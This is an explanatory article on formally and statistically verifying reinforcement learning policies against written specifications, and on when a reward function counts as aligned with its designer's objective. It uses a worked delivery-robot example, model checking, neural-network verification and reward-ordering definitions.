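# Verifying reinforcement learning agents against intended objectives, and what this has to do with reward design

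## What is compared when an agent is verified against its objective?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn it a high numerical score. The rule that assigns the score, called the reward function, is its writer's attempt to express in numbers what they want done. The agent learns only from those numbers. Verifying an agent means establishing that the behaviour it has learned is the behaviour people wanted. Several different comparisons are called verification, and some can give more certainty than others.

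### States, actions and returns

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), and a reward for each step, which is a single number. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that still matters. For a robot that can run out of power, the state must include the battery level as well as the position.

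A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may be fixed ("at the crossroads, turn left") or random ("turn left seven times in ten"). An agent that follows a policy produces a run, or trajectory: a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The sum of the rewards along the run is the return. Many tasks also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that scales down later rewards, so that the return becomes

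$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0 only the next reward counts. With γ = 1 all rewards count equally and the task is undiscounted.

The environment and sometimes the policy involve chance, so the same policy can yield a different return on every run. Training is meant to raise the average return, called the expected return. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return for a given reward function and environment, and there can be several such policies.

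The agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities, so it learns by trying actions and shifting towards those that led to reward. This process is not guaranteed to reach an optimal policy, especially in a large task where the policy is a neural network. But matching behaviour to objectives would be difficult even if training worked perfectly.

### A delivery robot

A delivery robot at a depot with a parcel can take a short route, take a long route, or wait one step and choose again. The short route takes one step and ends at the goal with probability 0.9 and in a breakdown with probability 0.1. The long route takes four steps and ends at the goal with probability 0.99 and in a breakdown with probability 0.01. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −50 for breaking down and −1 for every step, with no discounting. (Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement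 Learning Problems*, use the same +10 and −50 for success and a crash.) The owner has also written a specification, which is a precise statement of required behaviour. Under it, the robot must reach the goal unbroken with probability at least 0.95.

The expected returns of the two routes are

$$\text{short: } 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) - 1 = 3$$

$$\text{long: } 0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-50) - 4 = 5.4$$

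Waiting carries a penalty of 1 and leaves the robot where it was, so waiting once before taking the long route lowers the return to 4.4. The optimal policy takes the long route immediately, delivers with probability 0.99, and meets the specification.

A few other policies are worth having on the table, because return and specification sort them differently.

| Policy at the depot | Probability of unbroken delivery | Meets the specification | Expected return |
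|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 0.99 | yes | 5.4 |
| Coin toss between short and long | 0.945 | no | 4.2 |
| Short route | 0.90 | no | 3 |
| Wait with probability 3/4, otherwise long route | 0.99 | yes | 2.4 |
| Always wait | 0 | no | falls without limit |

The dawdling policy in the fourth row waits three times on average before it sets off. It meets the specification but earns less reward than the short route, which fails the specification.

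### Four objects under one word

In ordinary speech "the objective" of this robot could mean any of three things, and people often read a fourth off its behaviour.

- The intended objective is what the owner wants, whether or not she has written it down. Presumably she wants the parcel delivered reasonably soon, the robot intact and nobody knocked over on the way.
- The specification is her written requirement, the 0.95.
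- The reward function is the set of numbers +10, −50 and −1.
- The learned policy is what the robot does after training.

The specification, the reward function and what the owner wants can easily differ. The specification has no clause about time, so a robot that waits 999 steps on average before taking the long route would satisfy it, even though this would annoy the owner. The reward function does penalize time, but neither it nor the specification covers pedestrians.

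### Which comparisons admit proof

A mathematical proof can only compare objects that someone has defined precisely. Engineers mark this limit by distinguishing verification from validation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reproduces definitions in which verification confirms with objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements, while validation concerns the requirements of a specific intended use. Of the six pairs that the robot's four objects form, three contain only precise objects (policy and specification, policy and reward function, reward function and specification), and comparing them falls under verification. The other three pairs include the intended objective, and comparing those is validation.

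The most familiar comparison is between the policy and the specification. For the delivery robot, this only requires reading the transition probabilities and seeing that 0.99 exceeds 0.95. Larger models need an algorithm, and the methods that check them exhaustively are called model checking. The comparison always involves the environment as well as the policy. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that an agent's actions shape the situations it later meets, and that a policy that seems safe at every step can still reach an unsafe state when small errors compound over many steps. A proof about whole runs therefore needs a model of how the environment responds. They note that most methods assume this model is known or accurately approximated, but real systems face disturbances and changing conditions that it leaves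 out.

A person may instead have a reward function of her own and ask how well the policy does by that measure. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a policy π ε-value aligned when, in every state s,

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s) \le \varepsilon$$

Here R is the person's reward function, the first term is the best expected return any policy could achieve from s, and the second is the policy's expected return from s. If the default reward is the owner's own, the short route's expected return from the depot is 5.4 − 3 = 2.4 below the best. An owner who tolerates a loss of at most 1 would reject that route.

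If the policy, the reward function and the model are all known, this comparison is also a calculation. Brown and colleagues want a quicker method, a short test that a person could give to any robot. Their proofs assume that the robot acts optimally under some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of the same features that the person's reward uses. If the tester can only ask which actions the robot would take, exact verification is impossible, so they study heuristic tests for that case. If the person cannot write down her reward function, someone must first infer it from her choices.

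Comparing the reward with the specification means checking whether every policy that is optimal under the reward also satisfies the specification. This can be done before any agent exists. The robot has a single optimal policy, the long route, and it passes. If two policies tie for the highest return and only one of them passes, training may produce either, so the check must cover every optimal policy. Checking only optimal policies is still a weak test, as the dawdling policy shows. Knox sets a stricter standard, counting a reward function as perfectly aligned only if it orders all outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, as the person does.

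No proof can establish that a specification matches the intention behind it. Somebody has to ask the owner whether 0.95 is the right threshold or she would on reflection want 0.98, and how long the robot may dawdle, or show her runs and see which ones she objects to. The same is true when comparing the learned policy or the reward function with her intention. For the reward function, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes distilling a task description in ordinary language into fundamental objectives and measurable outcomes, choosing a subset of those outcomes that is easy to measure as the terms of the reward, and fitting the weights by asking for preferences. The answers come from an oracle, which may be a human expert, and the reward can hardly be better than those answers.

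Once the owner has stated some preferences, part of this work becomes exact. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains that a reward function and a discount factor together induce a preference order over runs and over probability distributions of runs. Suppose the owner says she prefers the dawdling robot, which arrives 99 times in 100, to the rushing one, which breaks one time in ten. The default reward gives 2.4 to the dawdler and 3 to the rusher, so it provably contradicts her preference. Agreement with her stated preferences is much weaker evidence that a reward function is right, because it may still conflict with a preference that nobody thought to ask about.

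### Proof, statistical guarantee and test

Even between two precise objects, the evidence can be of very different strength.

A proof over all cases shows that the property holds in every situation the model contains. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which argues for AI systems with quantitative guarantees, bases these guarantees on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The conclusion holds only relative to the model and the specification. If wet leaves raise the long route's real breakdown rate from 0.01 to 0.06, the proof is still correct about the model, but the real robot delivers with probability 0.94 and violates its requirement.

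A statistical guarantee allows one to conclude that the chance of failure lies below a stated bound, with a stated small risk that the conclusion is wrong. It needs no model, but it does need independent runs under the conditions that matter. Suppose the owner watches n runs and all of them end in delivery. If the robot's true failure rate were above 0.05, the probability of this result would be below 0.95ⁿ, which drops under 0.05 at n = 59. So 59 successes in a row support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the robot meets its specification. A robot on the short route would pass this test with a probability of about 0.002. The test also rejects many good robots, since one that takes the long route gets through 59 runs without a breakdown only about 55 per cent of the time. To accept such a robot more reliably, the owner has to permit some failures and watch more runs.

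Ordinary testing shows only how the agent behaved in the cases that somebody tried. An agent that takes the short route will make twenty clean deliveries 12 per cent of the time, so twenty clean deliveries don't rule that route out. A single failure refutes a specification of the form "never break", but not the owner's specification, which tolerates up to five failures in a hundred.

Engineers can test more effectively by searching for failures instead of waiting for them, which is called falsification. This finds faults well, but *Part-X* (2021) points out that when the testing budget runs out and no failure has turned up, such methods can't guarantee that none exists. It proposes an algorithm that also bounds the probability that failing behaviours exist and identifies the regions where they may occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020)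 also separates estimating the probability of failure from finding the most likely failure, and regards the estimate as the important one for acceptance and certification.

Sampling requires more runs as the stakes rise. To support a failure rate below one in a million at 95 per cent confidence, the owner would need about three million runs without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of the system's internal design as well as testing.

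### How the reward selects the policy

Now let the owner find the robot slow and raise the step cost from 1 to 2. The expected returns become

$$\text{short: } 9 - 5 - 2 = 2$$

$$\text{long: } 9.9 - 0.5 - 8 = 1.4$$

The optimal policy takes the short route, delivers with probability 0.9 and fails the specification. The routes, the robot and the specification have not changed.

For a general step cost c, the short route earns 4 − c and the long route earns 9.4 − 4c. The two are equal at c = 1.8, where both earn 2.2, and above that value the short route earns more. The reward function alone does not determine this threshold, which also depends on the breakdown probabilities and the lengths of the routes. With a step cost of 2, raising the breakdown penalty from 50 to 60 makes the long route better again, by 1.3 to 1. Discounting can also change which route is better. With the original step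 cost of 1 and γ = 0.85, the short route still earns 3, while the long route earns only about 2.59 if its outcome arrives on the fourth step.

Reward design affects which policy a verifier examines. Knox describes a reward function, together with its discounting, as ranking all policies by expected return, so any change to the reward may change the ranking. An agent that learns well ends up with the top-ranked policy, and that is the policy the verifier examines. A verifier may correctly reject the short route, but if the owner retrains on the same reward, she will get the short route again. A certificate for the long-route policy no longer suffices after an edit to the step cost, since the retrained robot may follow a different policy. Such edits are routine because designers commonly arrive at these numbers by trial and error.

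### Two lines of research

One body of work began from the suspicion that the written objective is wrong. Brown and colleagues build on a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell about recovering a reward function from behaviour. Infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so good behaviour alone does not reveal what an agent is optimising. In 2018 a DeepMind team, as Analytics India Magazine reported, distinguished the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what is used to build the system) and the revealed specification (what the system's behaviour amounts to). These are close to intention, reward and policy. Most research on value alignment aimed to train agents whose behaviour matched a person's wishes. Brown and colleagues objected that this research gave no way to check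 whether the match had been achieved, and to their knowledge they were the first to define that check as a problem in its own right.

Practitioners of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and controllers, take the written requirement as given and check whether the system satisfies it. For requirements about behaviour over time, Marzari and colleagues point to linear temporal logic, which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli and can express statements such as "reach the goal and never break". To check a policy against such a formula, a verifier translates the formula into an automaton, a state machine that tracks progress towards satisfying or violating it, and then analyses the policy, environment and automaton together. The combined model can be exponentially larger than the original system.

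## How is a trained policy checked against a written specification?

In the depot example, the robot's policy could be compared with its specification by looking at the transition probabilities. That stops working when a task has thousands of states and a run can return to the same state many times. Probabilistic model checking handles such cases. The user supplies a model of the environment, a policy and a formula, and a program called a model checker computes the probability that the formula holds when the policy acts in the model. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) points out that a model checker such as the open-source program Storm computes this probability on the whole model, up to a small numerical error, whereas simulation only estimates it from sampled runs.

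### From a policy to a probability

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) divides the classical workflow into building the model, solving it and extracting diagnostic information. To build the model, the user writes down the MDP and labels its states with the relevant facts, here "goal" and "broken". The check does not require the reward function.

An MDP leaves open which action the agent takes. Once the policy fills this in, what remains is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with known probabilities and has no choices left in it. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compute the chain's transition probabilities as

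$$P_\pi(s, s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s, a, s')$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(s, a, s') is the probability that this action leads to s'. For the robot that tosses a coin between the two routes, treating each route as one transition, the probability of moving from the depot to the goal is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.945.

The owner's requirement becomes a formula in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL):

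$$P_{\ge 0.95}(\neg \text{broken} \;\, U \;\, \text{goal})$$

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until". A run satisfies the part in brackets if it reaches a goal state without first passing through a broken state. A formula that only required reaching the goal would count it as a success if someone towed a broken robot there. The subscript requires the satisfying runs to have a total probability of at least 0.95.

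To find that total, the model checker sets up one linear equation per state. Let x be the probability of success from the depot under the dawdling policy, which waits with probability 3/4 and otherwise takes the long route. Waiting leads back to the depot, where the probability of success is again x, so

$$x = 0.75x + 0.25 \times 0.99$$

and x = 0.99. For the robot that always waits, the equation is x = x, which every number solves. The correct answer is the smallest non-negative solution, 0. A model checker can avoid the ambiguity by first searching for states from which the goal is unreachable and setting their values to 0.

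Now suppose the owner has a second site, where the whole journey depends on one icy junction. On each attempt the robot gets across and delivers with probability 0.78, slips back to where it was with probability 0.2, and breaks with probability 0.02. Then

$$x = 0.78 + 0.2x$$

and x = 0.78 / 0.8 = 0.975. The policy passes. If the real probability of breaking is 0.05, and that of getting across is therefore 0.75, the same calculation gives 0.75 / 0.8 = 0.9375 and the policy fails. With the chance of slipping held at 0.2, the verdict changes at a breakage probability of 0.04.

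An error of this size in the model is easy to make. An engineer who sees one breakdown in fifty attempts will estimate the probability of a breakdown at 0.02, but if the true probability is 0.05, fifty attempts still produce at most one breakdown about 28 per cent of the time.

One remedy is to include the uncertainty in the model. Volk and colleagues describe interval MDPs, in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a stated range. If the owner knows only that the junction breaks the robot with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05, the probability of success lies between 0.9375 and 0.9875, and she has no proof that the robot meets its requirement. She does learn which probability she must measure more precisely to find out whether it does.

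### Solving large models

With a million states there are a million equations. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) explains that linear programming gives exact answers in theory but often performs worse than other methods beyond a few thousand states. Storm and PRISM, another widely used model checker, therefore use variants of value iteration by default. Value iteration starts with a guess and repeatedly uses the equations to update it. At the icy junction, starting from 0, it produces 0.78, 0.936, 0.9672 and so on, approaching 0.975.

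Until about a decade ago, according to Brázdil and colleagues, popular model checkers computed only such lower bounds and had no sound rule for when to stop, so a program could finish while still far from the true value. Computing a second sequence of upper bounds, starting from 1, solves this. At the junction, the upper bounds are 0.98, 0.976 and 0.9752. After three rounds, the true value must lie between 0.9672 and 0.9752, which is already enough to pass the policy.

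Loops can prevent the upper sequence from converging. Suppose the owner wants to know the best delivery probability that any policy could achieve from the depot. The answer is 0.99, but an upper bound that starts at 1 stays there, because waiting leads back to the depot and so always has the same bound as the depot itself. Brázdil and colleagues identify regions where an agent can remain indefinitely as the only obstacle to convergence, and their algorithms detect and treat these regions during the computation. They also say that memory limits ordinary value iteration to models with at most a few million states, though exploring only the relevant part of a model can sometimes get around this.

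### Requirements that need memory

Suppose the robot must first fetch a parcel from a shelf, then bring it to the goal, and never break. Its position no longer shows how much of the task it has done, since it may pass the same corner with or without the parcel. In linear temporal logic (LTL) the requirement is

$$\Box \neg \text{broken} \;\wedge\; \Diamond(\text{shelf} \wedge \Diamond\, \text{goal})$$

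with □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and ∧ for "and". If nothing can happen to the robot after a delivery, an automaton with four states can track the progress of a run: nothing fetched, parcel fetched, parcel delivered, robot broken. The model checker then builds a new chain whose states are pairs, each consisting of a position and a state of the automaton. In the product, the probability of satisfying the formula is simply the probability of reaching a pair marked "delivered", and the linear equations apply as before.

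With 100 positions, the product has at most 400 pairs. But if the robot must visit ten shelves in any order, the automaton needs a different state for each set of shelves already visited. Ten shelves have 1,024 subsets, so the product can exceed 100,000 pairs with the same 100 positions. Each additional shelf doubles the number. Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić (2025) state in *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* that translating LTL formulas into automata takes exponential time in general.

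Some requirements have no end point. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to keep visiting two offices. The automaton for this requirement has three states and cycles through them as the robot completes its visits. It is a Büchi automaton, which means it accepts a run if the run returns to a designated accepting state infinitely often. A model checker can compute the probability of this without simulating an infinite run. With probability 1, a run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and then visits each state in that set infinitely often. The model checker therefore only needs to compute the probability of entering a set that contains an accepting state.

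Requiring an agent to eventually reach its goal is worth the trouble because an agent can easily stay safe without completing its task. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous vehicle with a planner that produced a sharp turn, a steering controller that limited the steering rate at low speed, and a safety system that braked when the vehicle strayed from its path near an obstacle. Braking tightened the steering limit, which made the turn harder, and the vehicle could get stuck at the corner. The stuck vehicle may satisfy "never collide" while violating "eventually reach the checkpoint".

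Written rules may also contradict each other. The same paper cites two Singapore driving handbooks. One suggests leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked car, and the other forbids crossing a solid double white line. If a car is badly parked in a narrow lane, no policy that drives past it can obey both rules. A verifier would reject every such policy because of a fault in the specification.

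### Checking trained networks state by state

Gross and Spieker applied the method to neural-network policies for three small games, trained with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In Freeway a chicken crosses a busy road, in Avoidance an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid, and in Crazy Climber a player climbs a wall while objects fall. Their program starts in the initial state, queries the network for its action probabilities, adds every state that can follow, and repeats until no new states appear. The program uses only the network's outputs, so the number of layers and neurons does not limit it, but it requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory.

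These policies choose their actions at random. An earlier and quicker method pretended that the policy always takes its most probable action. Gross and Spieker ran both:

| Game and property | Most probable action only | Actual random policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: chicken reaches the other side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Avoidance: collision in fewer than 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
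| Crazy Climber: collision at any time | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because the simplified policy never collides while the real one is certain to collide eventually. The property has no time limit, so a small chance of a fatal move at every level adds up to certainty over an endless climb. The policy had an average reward of about 76 in training, at one point per level, so it evidently climbs many levels before colliding. A property with a deadline would probably have been more informative. Nearly all of the running time went into building the chains rather than solving them.

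A policy can choose the right action in most states and still fail such a check. In Gross's experiments, a large language model wrote the weights of small policy networks directly, then corrected them on a set of states with known optimal actions. One correction raised a network's agreement with the optimal actions to 98.4 per cent but made it violate a requirement about fuel reserves. Feedback from the model checker fixed the violation in one round.

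### Testing where decisions matter

Many decisions have no effect on safety, so a verifier may be able to skip them. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in an algorithm that starts with a model of the environment and treats the policy as unknown. For every state, the algorithm computes the highest and lowest probabilities of staying safe that any policy could achieve. If the lowest meets the threshold, the state is verified whatever the policy does there, and if the highest falls short, no policy could be safe from that state.

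The algorithm ranks the states in between by how much the choice of action changes the best safety still achievable. It then queries the policy at the highest-ranked states, deletes the actions the policy did not choose, and recomputes both bounds, which move closer together as more choices become fixed.

Checking the delivery robot takes only one query, because the depot is the only place where it has a choice. Suppose the robot must avoid breaking with probability at least 0.95. Before the query, the lower bound on this probability at the depot is 0.9, from taking the short route, and the upper bound is 1, from waiting forever. The query returns "long route", and both bounds become 0.99, so the policy meets the requirement.

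Pranger and colleagues tried the algorithm on a policy for a grid of 49 cells with lava and slippery tiles, which has 196 states once the agent's orientation is included. They had trained the policy from one fixed starting position, and the requirement was never to enter the lava. The algorithm classified every state after 33 queries and about 12 seconds, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When they queried states in random order, they had to query almost all of them, which took about 26 seconds. A second policy, trained from random positions, proved safe in every state from which safety was possible.

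On a drone task with 25,517 states, the ranking cut the running time at one wind setting from about 1,793 seconds to 270. In the two strongest winds, it also revealed 15 and 775 states from which the policies, though designed for safety, were unsafe even though safe behaviour was possible. For the Atari game Skiing, with roughly 2.2 million states, a full check took 127 minutes. Grouping similar states and testing a fifth of each group reduced this to 86 minutes. However, Pranger and colleagues concede that the grouped version can miss unsafe behaviour, which makes it a test rather than a proof of safety.

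### Checking a single decision of a neural network

All of these methods list states one by one, but a robot with a laser scanner receives distances as real numbers, so no list can contain every possible scan. Verifiers for neural networks check whole regions of inputs at once. The user specifies a region X, such as every scan that sensor noise could produce when an obstacle is directly ahead, and a set Y of unsafe outputs, such as those in which "forward" scores highest. The verifier determines whether any input in X gives an output in Y. It needs no model of the environment because it checks only a single decision, not what happens afterward.

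One strategy is to search for an input that violates the specification. The verifier translates the network and the unsafe condition into constraints and passes them to a solver. If the solver finds a solution, that solution is a specific scan that makes the robot drive into the obstacle. If it proves that no solution exists, the decision is safe throughout X.

The network's nonlinear units make the search hard. The common type, ReLU, outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. Fifty units have about 10¹⁵ on-off patterns, and in bad cases a solver must work through a large share of them. Marzari and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

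The other strategy propagates bounds through the network. Suppose a toy network takes one sensor reading x between 0 and 1 and computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, 1 − x). The robot drives forward if a + b exceeds 1.6. The sum is always 1, so the robot never drives forward. A simple bounding method bounds a and b separately, each between 0 and 1, and adds these bounds to get a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. This range is an over-approximation because it contains every output the network can produce and many that it cannot.

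If the over-approximated output set does not overlap the unsafe set, the decision is safe for every input in X. If the two sets partly overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the policy may never produce the outputs in the overlap. This is the case here, where the output range is 0 to 2 and the unsafe set is everything above 1.6. The bounds alone prove a violation only if the whole output range lies inside the unsafe set, because then every input in X produces an unsafe output.

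The usual response to an inconclusive result is to split the input region and check each part separately, a method called branch and bound. For x between 0 and 0.5, a lies between 0 and 0.5 and b between 0.5 and 1, so the sum is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same limit, so the whole region is safe. With many inputs, the number of pieces can grow exponentially, so the problem remains hard.

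An engineer repairing a policy may want to know all the inputs that lead to unsafe actions. Counting or listing them exactly is harder still. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds on an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. A method called PREMAP covered 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and a sampling-based method covered 90.5 per cent in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06 per cent.

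### Proofs about whole runs

To prove a property of a run in a continuous environment, the verifier has to alternate between the network and a model of how the environment responds. For example, a robot in a corridor might have a policy that takes it from position x, in metres, to 0.5x + 2. It starts somewhere between 0 and 6, and there is a stairwell beyond 10.

Forward reachability analysis tracks the set of all positions the robot could occupy. After one step the robot is between 2 and 5 metres, after two it is between 3 and 4.5, and the set keeps shrinking towards the 4-metre mark without ever reaching the stairwell. Manganaris and colleagues also describe the reverse computation, which starts from the unsafe set and finds every state that could lead into it. The engineer then knows that the robot is safe if it starts anywhere outside those states.

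The sets computed for a real network are over-approximations, and the excess carries over from each step to the next. If every step made the set 10 per cent too wide, after fifty steps it would be about 117 times too wide and would overlap with almost anything. Early tools enclosed the possible states in boxes, and their sets grew far too wide. Later tools, such as Sherlock and Verisig, approximate the network by polynomials and stay closer to the true set. Even so, Manganaris and colleagues find that set propagation has succeeded mostly in small simulated domains, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

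A certificate is a function over states whose local conditions, once checked, prove a property of every run without following any of them. For the corridor, take the barrier function B(x) = x − 8. It is negative at every starting position and positive everywhere in the stairwell. If B is at most 0, then x is at most 8, so the next position is at most 6, where B is still negative. The robot therefore never enters the stairwell. A Lyapunov function can prove progress towards a target. It measures the distance left to go and must decrease along every run. Here V(x) = |x − 4| halves at each step, so the robot closes in on the 4-metre mark.

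For complicated systems, researchers find the certificate function by training a second neural network, although a learned value function can sometimes serve instead. Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, and Manganaris and colleagues warn that the network may violate them elsewhere and so certify nothing. A solver must therefore verify the certificate across the whole region and return any counterexample for further training. Marzari and colleagues conclude that these methods shift the burden of verification without removing it.

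Where chance plays a part, a supermartingale can take the place of the barrier. This is a function whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. Suppose such a function W is never negative and equals 1 in the broken state. Then the probability of ever breaking is at most the value of W at the start. For the icy junction, set W to 0 at the goal and to w at the junction. The condition is

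$$0.2w + 0.02 \le w$$

which holds for every w from 0.025 upwards. Choosing w = 0.04 proves that the robot breaks with probability at most 0.04. Since it cannot slip back for ever except with probability 0, it delivers with probability at least 0.96, and nobody had to compute the exact figure of 0.975. If the breakage probability is 0.05, w must be at least 0.0625, and the proof of 0.95 is no longer available. As Akshay and colleagues recount, researchers developed such certificates for probabilistic programs with infinitely many states, where listing the states is out of the question.

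### Sampling when the model is unknown

Where there is no trustworthy model, sampled runs can take its place, as in the owner's test of 59 deliveries. Statistical model checking can also estimate the probability of success itself. To get within ε of it, with a risk of at most δ of being further off, it is enough by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, to observe

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

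independent runs. A margin of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400. The number does not depend on how many states the system has, which explains the appeal of sampling for systems that no model checker can hold in memory. But a tenfold smaller margin takes a hundred times as many runs, and Marzari and colleagues list rare failures among the open problems.

Runs without a fixed end are also hard to check. A robot that is still waiting after 10,000 steps has neither delivered nor failed, and a longer simulation may not help. Most statistical methods therefore handle only properties that have a deadline or are discounted. Brázdil and colleagues give an algorithm that bounds the highest achievable probability of satisfying a property without a deadline, even when the transition probabilities are unknown. The upper and lower bounds are correct with high probability, but a significant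 error is always possible.

### What current tools can handle

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues shows that tools for verifying single decisions are mature, while those for verifying whole runs are less developed. For single decisions, tools that propagate bounds, such as α,β-CROWN, outperform exact solvers as the number of properties grows. This finding comes from benchmarks that test fully connected ReLU networks with a handful of discrete actions for robustness to sensor noise, on tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. Only three of the methods in the survey's overview analyze more than one step, and there are no standard benchmarks for whole runs.

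Policies with memory are harder to verify. A recurrent network carries an internal state from step to step, and only some internal states can arise from a real history. It is hard to compute which ones, so a verifier may report a violation that could never occur. Many verification tools assume that a network is piecewise linear, but transformers, the architecture behind language models, contain operations that are not. Verifying several agents together is also harder, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents.

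### What a pass covers

A pass proves the stated property, in the modelled environment, for the fixed policy that the verifier examined. In Gross and Spieker's result for Freeway, the 0.7 is the probability that the chicken ever reaches the other side, with no time limit. The environment is a reduced version of the Atari game, with fewer pixels and the chicken placed in the middle column. The policy is a single network from a single training run, and it samples its actions from the probabilities it learned. Retraining the network calls for a new check, and so does changing how the agent selects actions. In Crazy Climber, making the agent always take its most probable action, with the same weights, changes the probability of a collision from 1 to 0.

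## When does a reward function count as aligned with the objective?

Every retrained policy needs a new check, so an engineer would like to know whether all policies that are optimal under the reward function behave acceptably. Researchers call a reward function aligned if it has roughly this property. They define "acceptably" in several ways, and the same reward function can meet one definition but not another.

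### Comparing optimal policies

Suppose the person has a reward function R of her own and the agent trains on another one, R'. Brown and colleagues write OPT(R) for the set of all policies that are optimal under R, including random ones that choose only among equally good actions. They count R' as aligned with R if

$$\text{OPT}(R') \subseteq \text{OPT}(R)$$

so that every policy that is optimal under R' is also optimal under R. All the reward functions that satisfy this condition form the aligned reward set of R. An agent that reaches any optimum of R' then loses nothing by the person's own measure, in any state, which is ε-value alignment with ε = 0. The inclusion may be strict. If the owner does not mind which of two equally long corridors the robot takes, R' may favour the left one.

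Requiring only that some good policy be optimal under R' is not enough, because bad policies may be optimal too. Brown and colleagues call the set of rewards under which a policy π is optimal the consistent reward set of π. This set always contains the all-zero reward, under which even waiting at the depot forever is optimal. A less trivial case is the delivery robot with a step cost of 1.8, where the two routes tie. The long route is optimal, but so is choosing between them by coin toss, which fails the specification.

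Brown and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring good actions to be strictly better than bad ones under R', and they build their alignment test from the resulting inequalities.

### The condition for the long route

For the delivery robot the condition fits on one line. Let g be the reward for reaching the goal, b the size of the penalty for breaking and c the cost of a step. The expected returns are

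$$\text{short: } 0.9g - 0.1b - c$$

$$\text{long: } 0.99g - 0.01b - 4c$$

and the long route earns more when

$$0.09\,(g + b) > 3c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad g + b > 33.3\,c$$

The number 33.3 is the long route's three extra steps divided by its extra 0.09 probability of success. The default reward has g + b = 60 and c = 1, so it passes easily. With a step cost of 2, g + b would have to exceed 66.7, which is why that edit made the robot take the short route.

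Only the sum of g and b matters, because every run that leaves the depot ends in exactly one of the two outcomes. A reward of +60 for a delivery and 0 for a breakdown makes the long route better by the same 2.4 as the default does. The step cost must also be positive, because if it is zero, the robot loses nothing by delaying, and every policy that eventually takes the long route is optimal.

### Matching the whole ordering

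Knox's stricter standard covers the whole ordering over runs and gambles, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* writes as

$$\eta_A \succsim \eta_B \iff \mathbb{E}_{\eta_A}[G] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\eta_B}[G]$$

where η_A and η_B are probability distributions over runs and G is the return. The reward is perfectly aligned if the person's own preferences give the same answer for every pair.

In Knox's example, a car can arrive safely, stay parked or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. These returns rank the outcomes correctly, but a drive with a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, which is more than the 0 for staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked, and the return for a crash would have to be below −90 to match that preference. The mismatch doesn't affect the optimal policy if the car can arrive safely every time. Comparisons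 like this can also be used to check rewards already in use, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards it examined.

One reason to require agreement on the whole ordering of policies is that training often stops short of the optimum, so which of two mediocre policies the agent prefers may decide where it ends up. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* adds that an agent may learn while it is already in use. In that case, its performance over its whole lifetime matters, so a definition based only on optimal policies is too narrow.

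This standard is very demanding, however. By a classical result in utility theory, two return functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. Once the owner has fixed the values of two runs, her preferences between gambles determine the value of every other run. Knox assumes that people have such a ranking of all gambles, which seems optimistic given the psychological evidence that people reason badly about probabilities.

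### Expectations in the real environment

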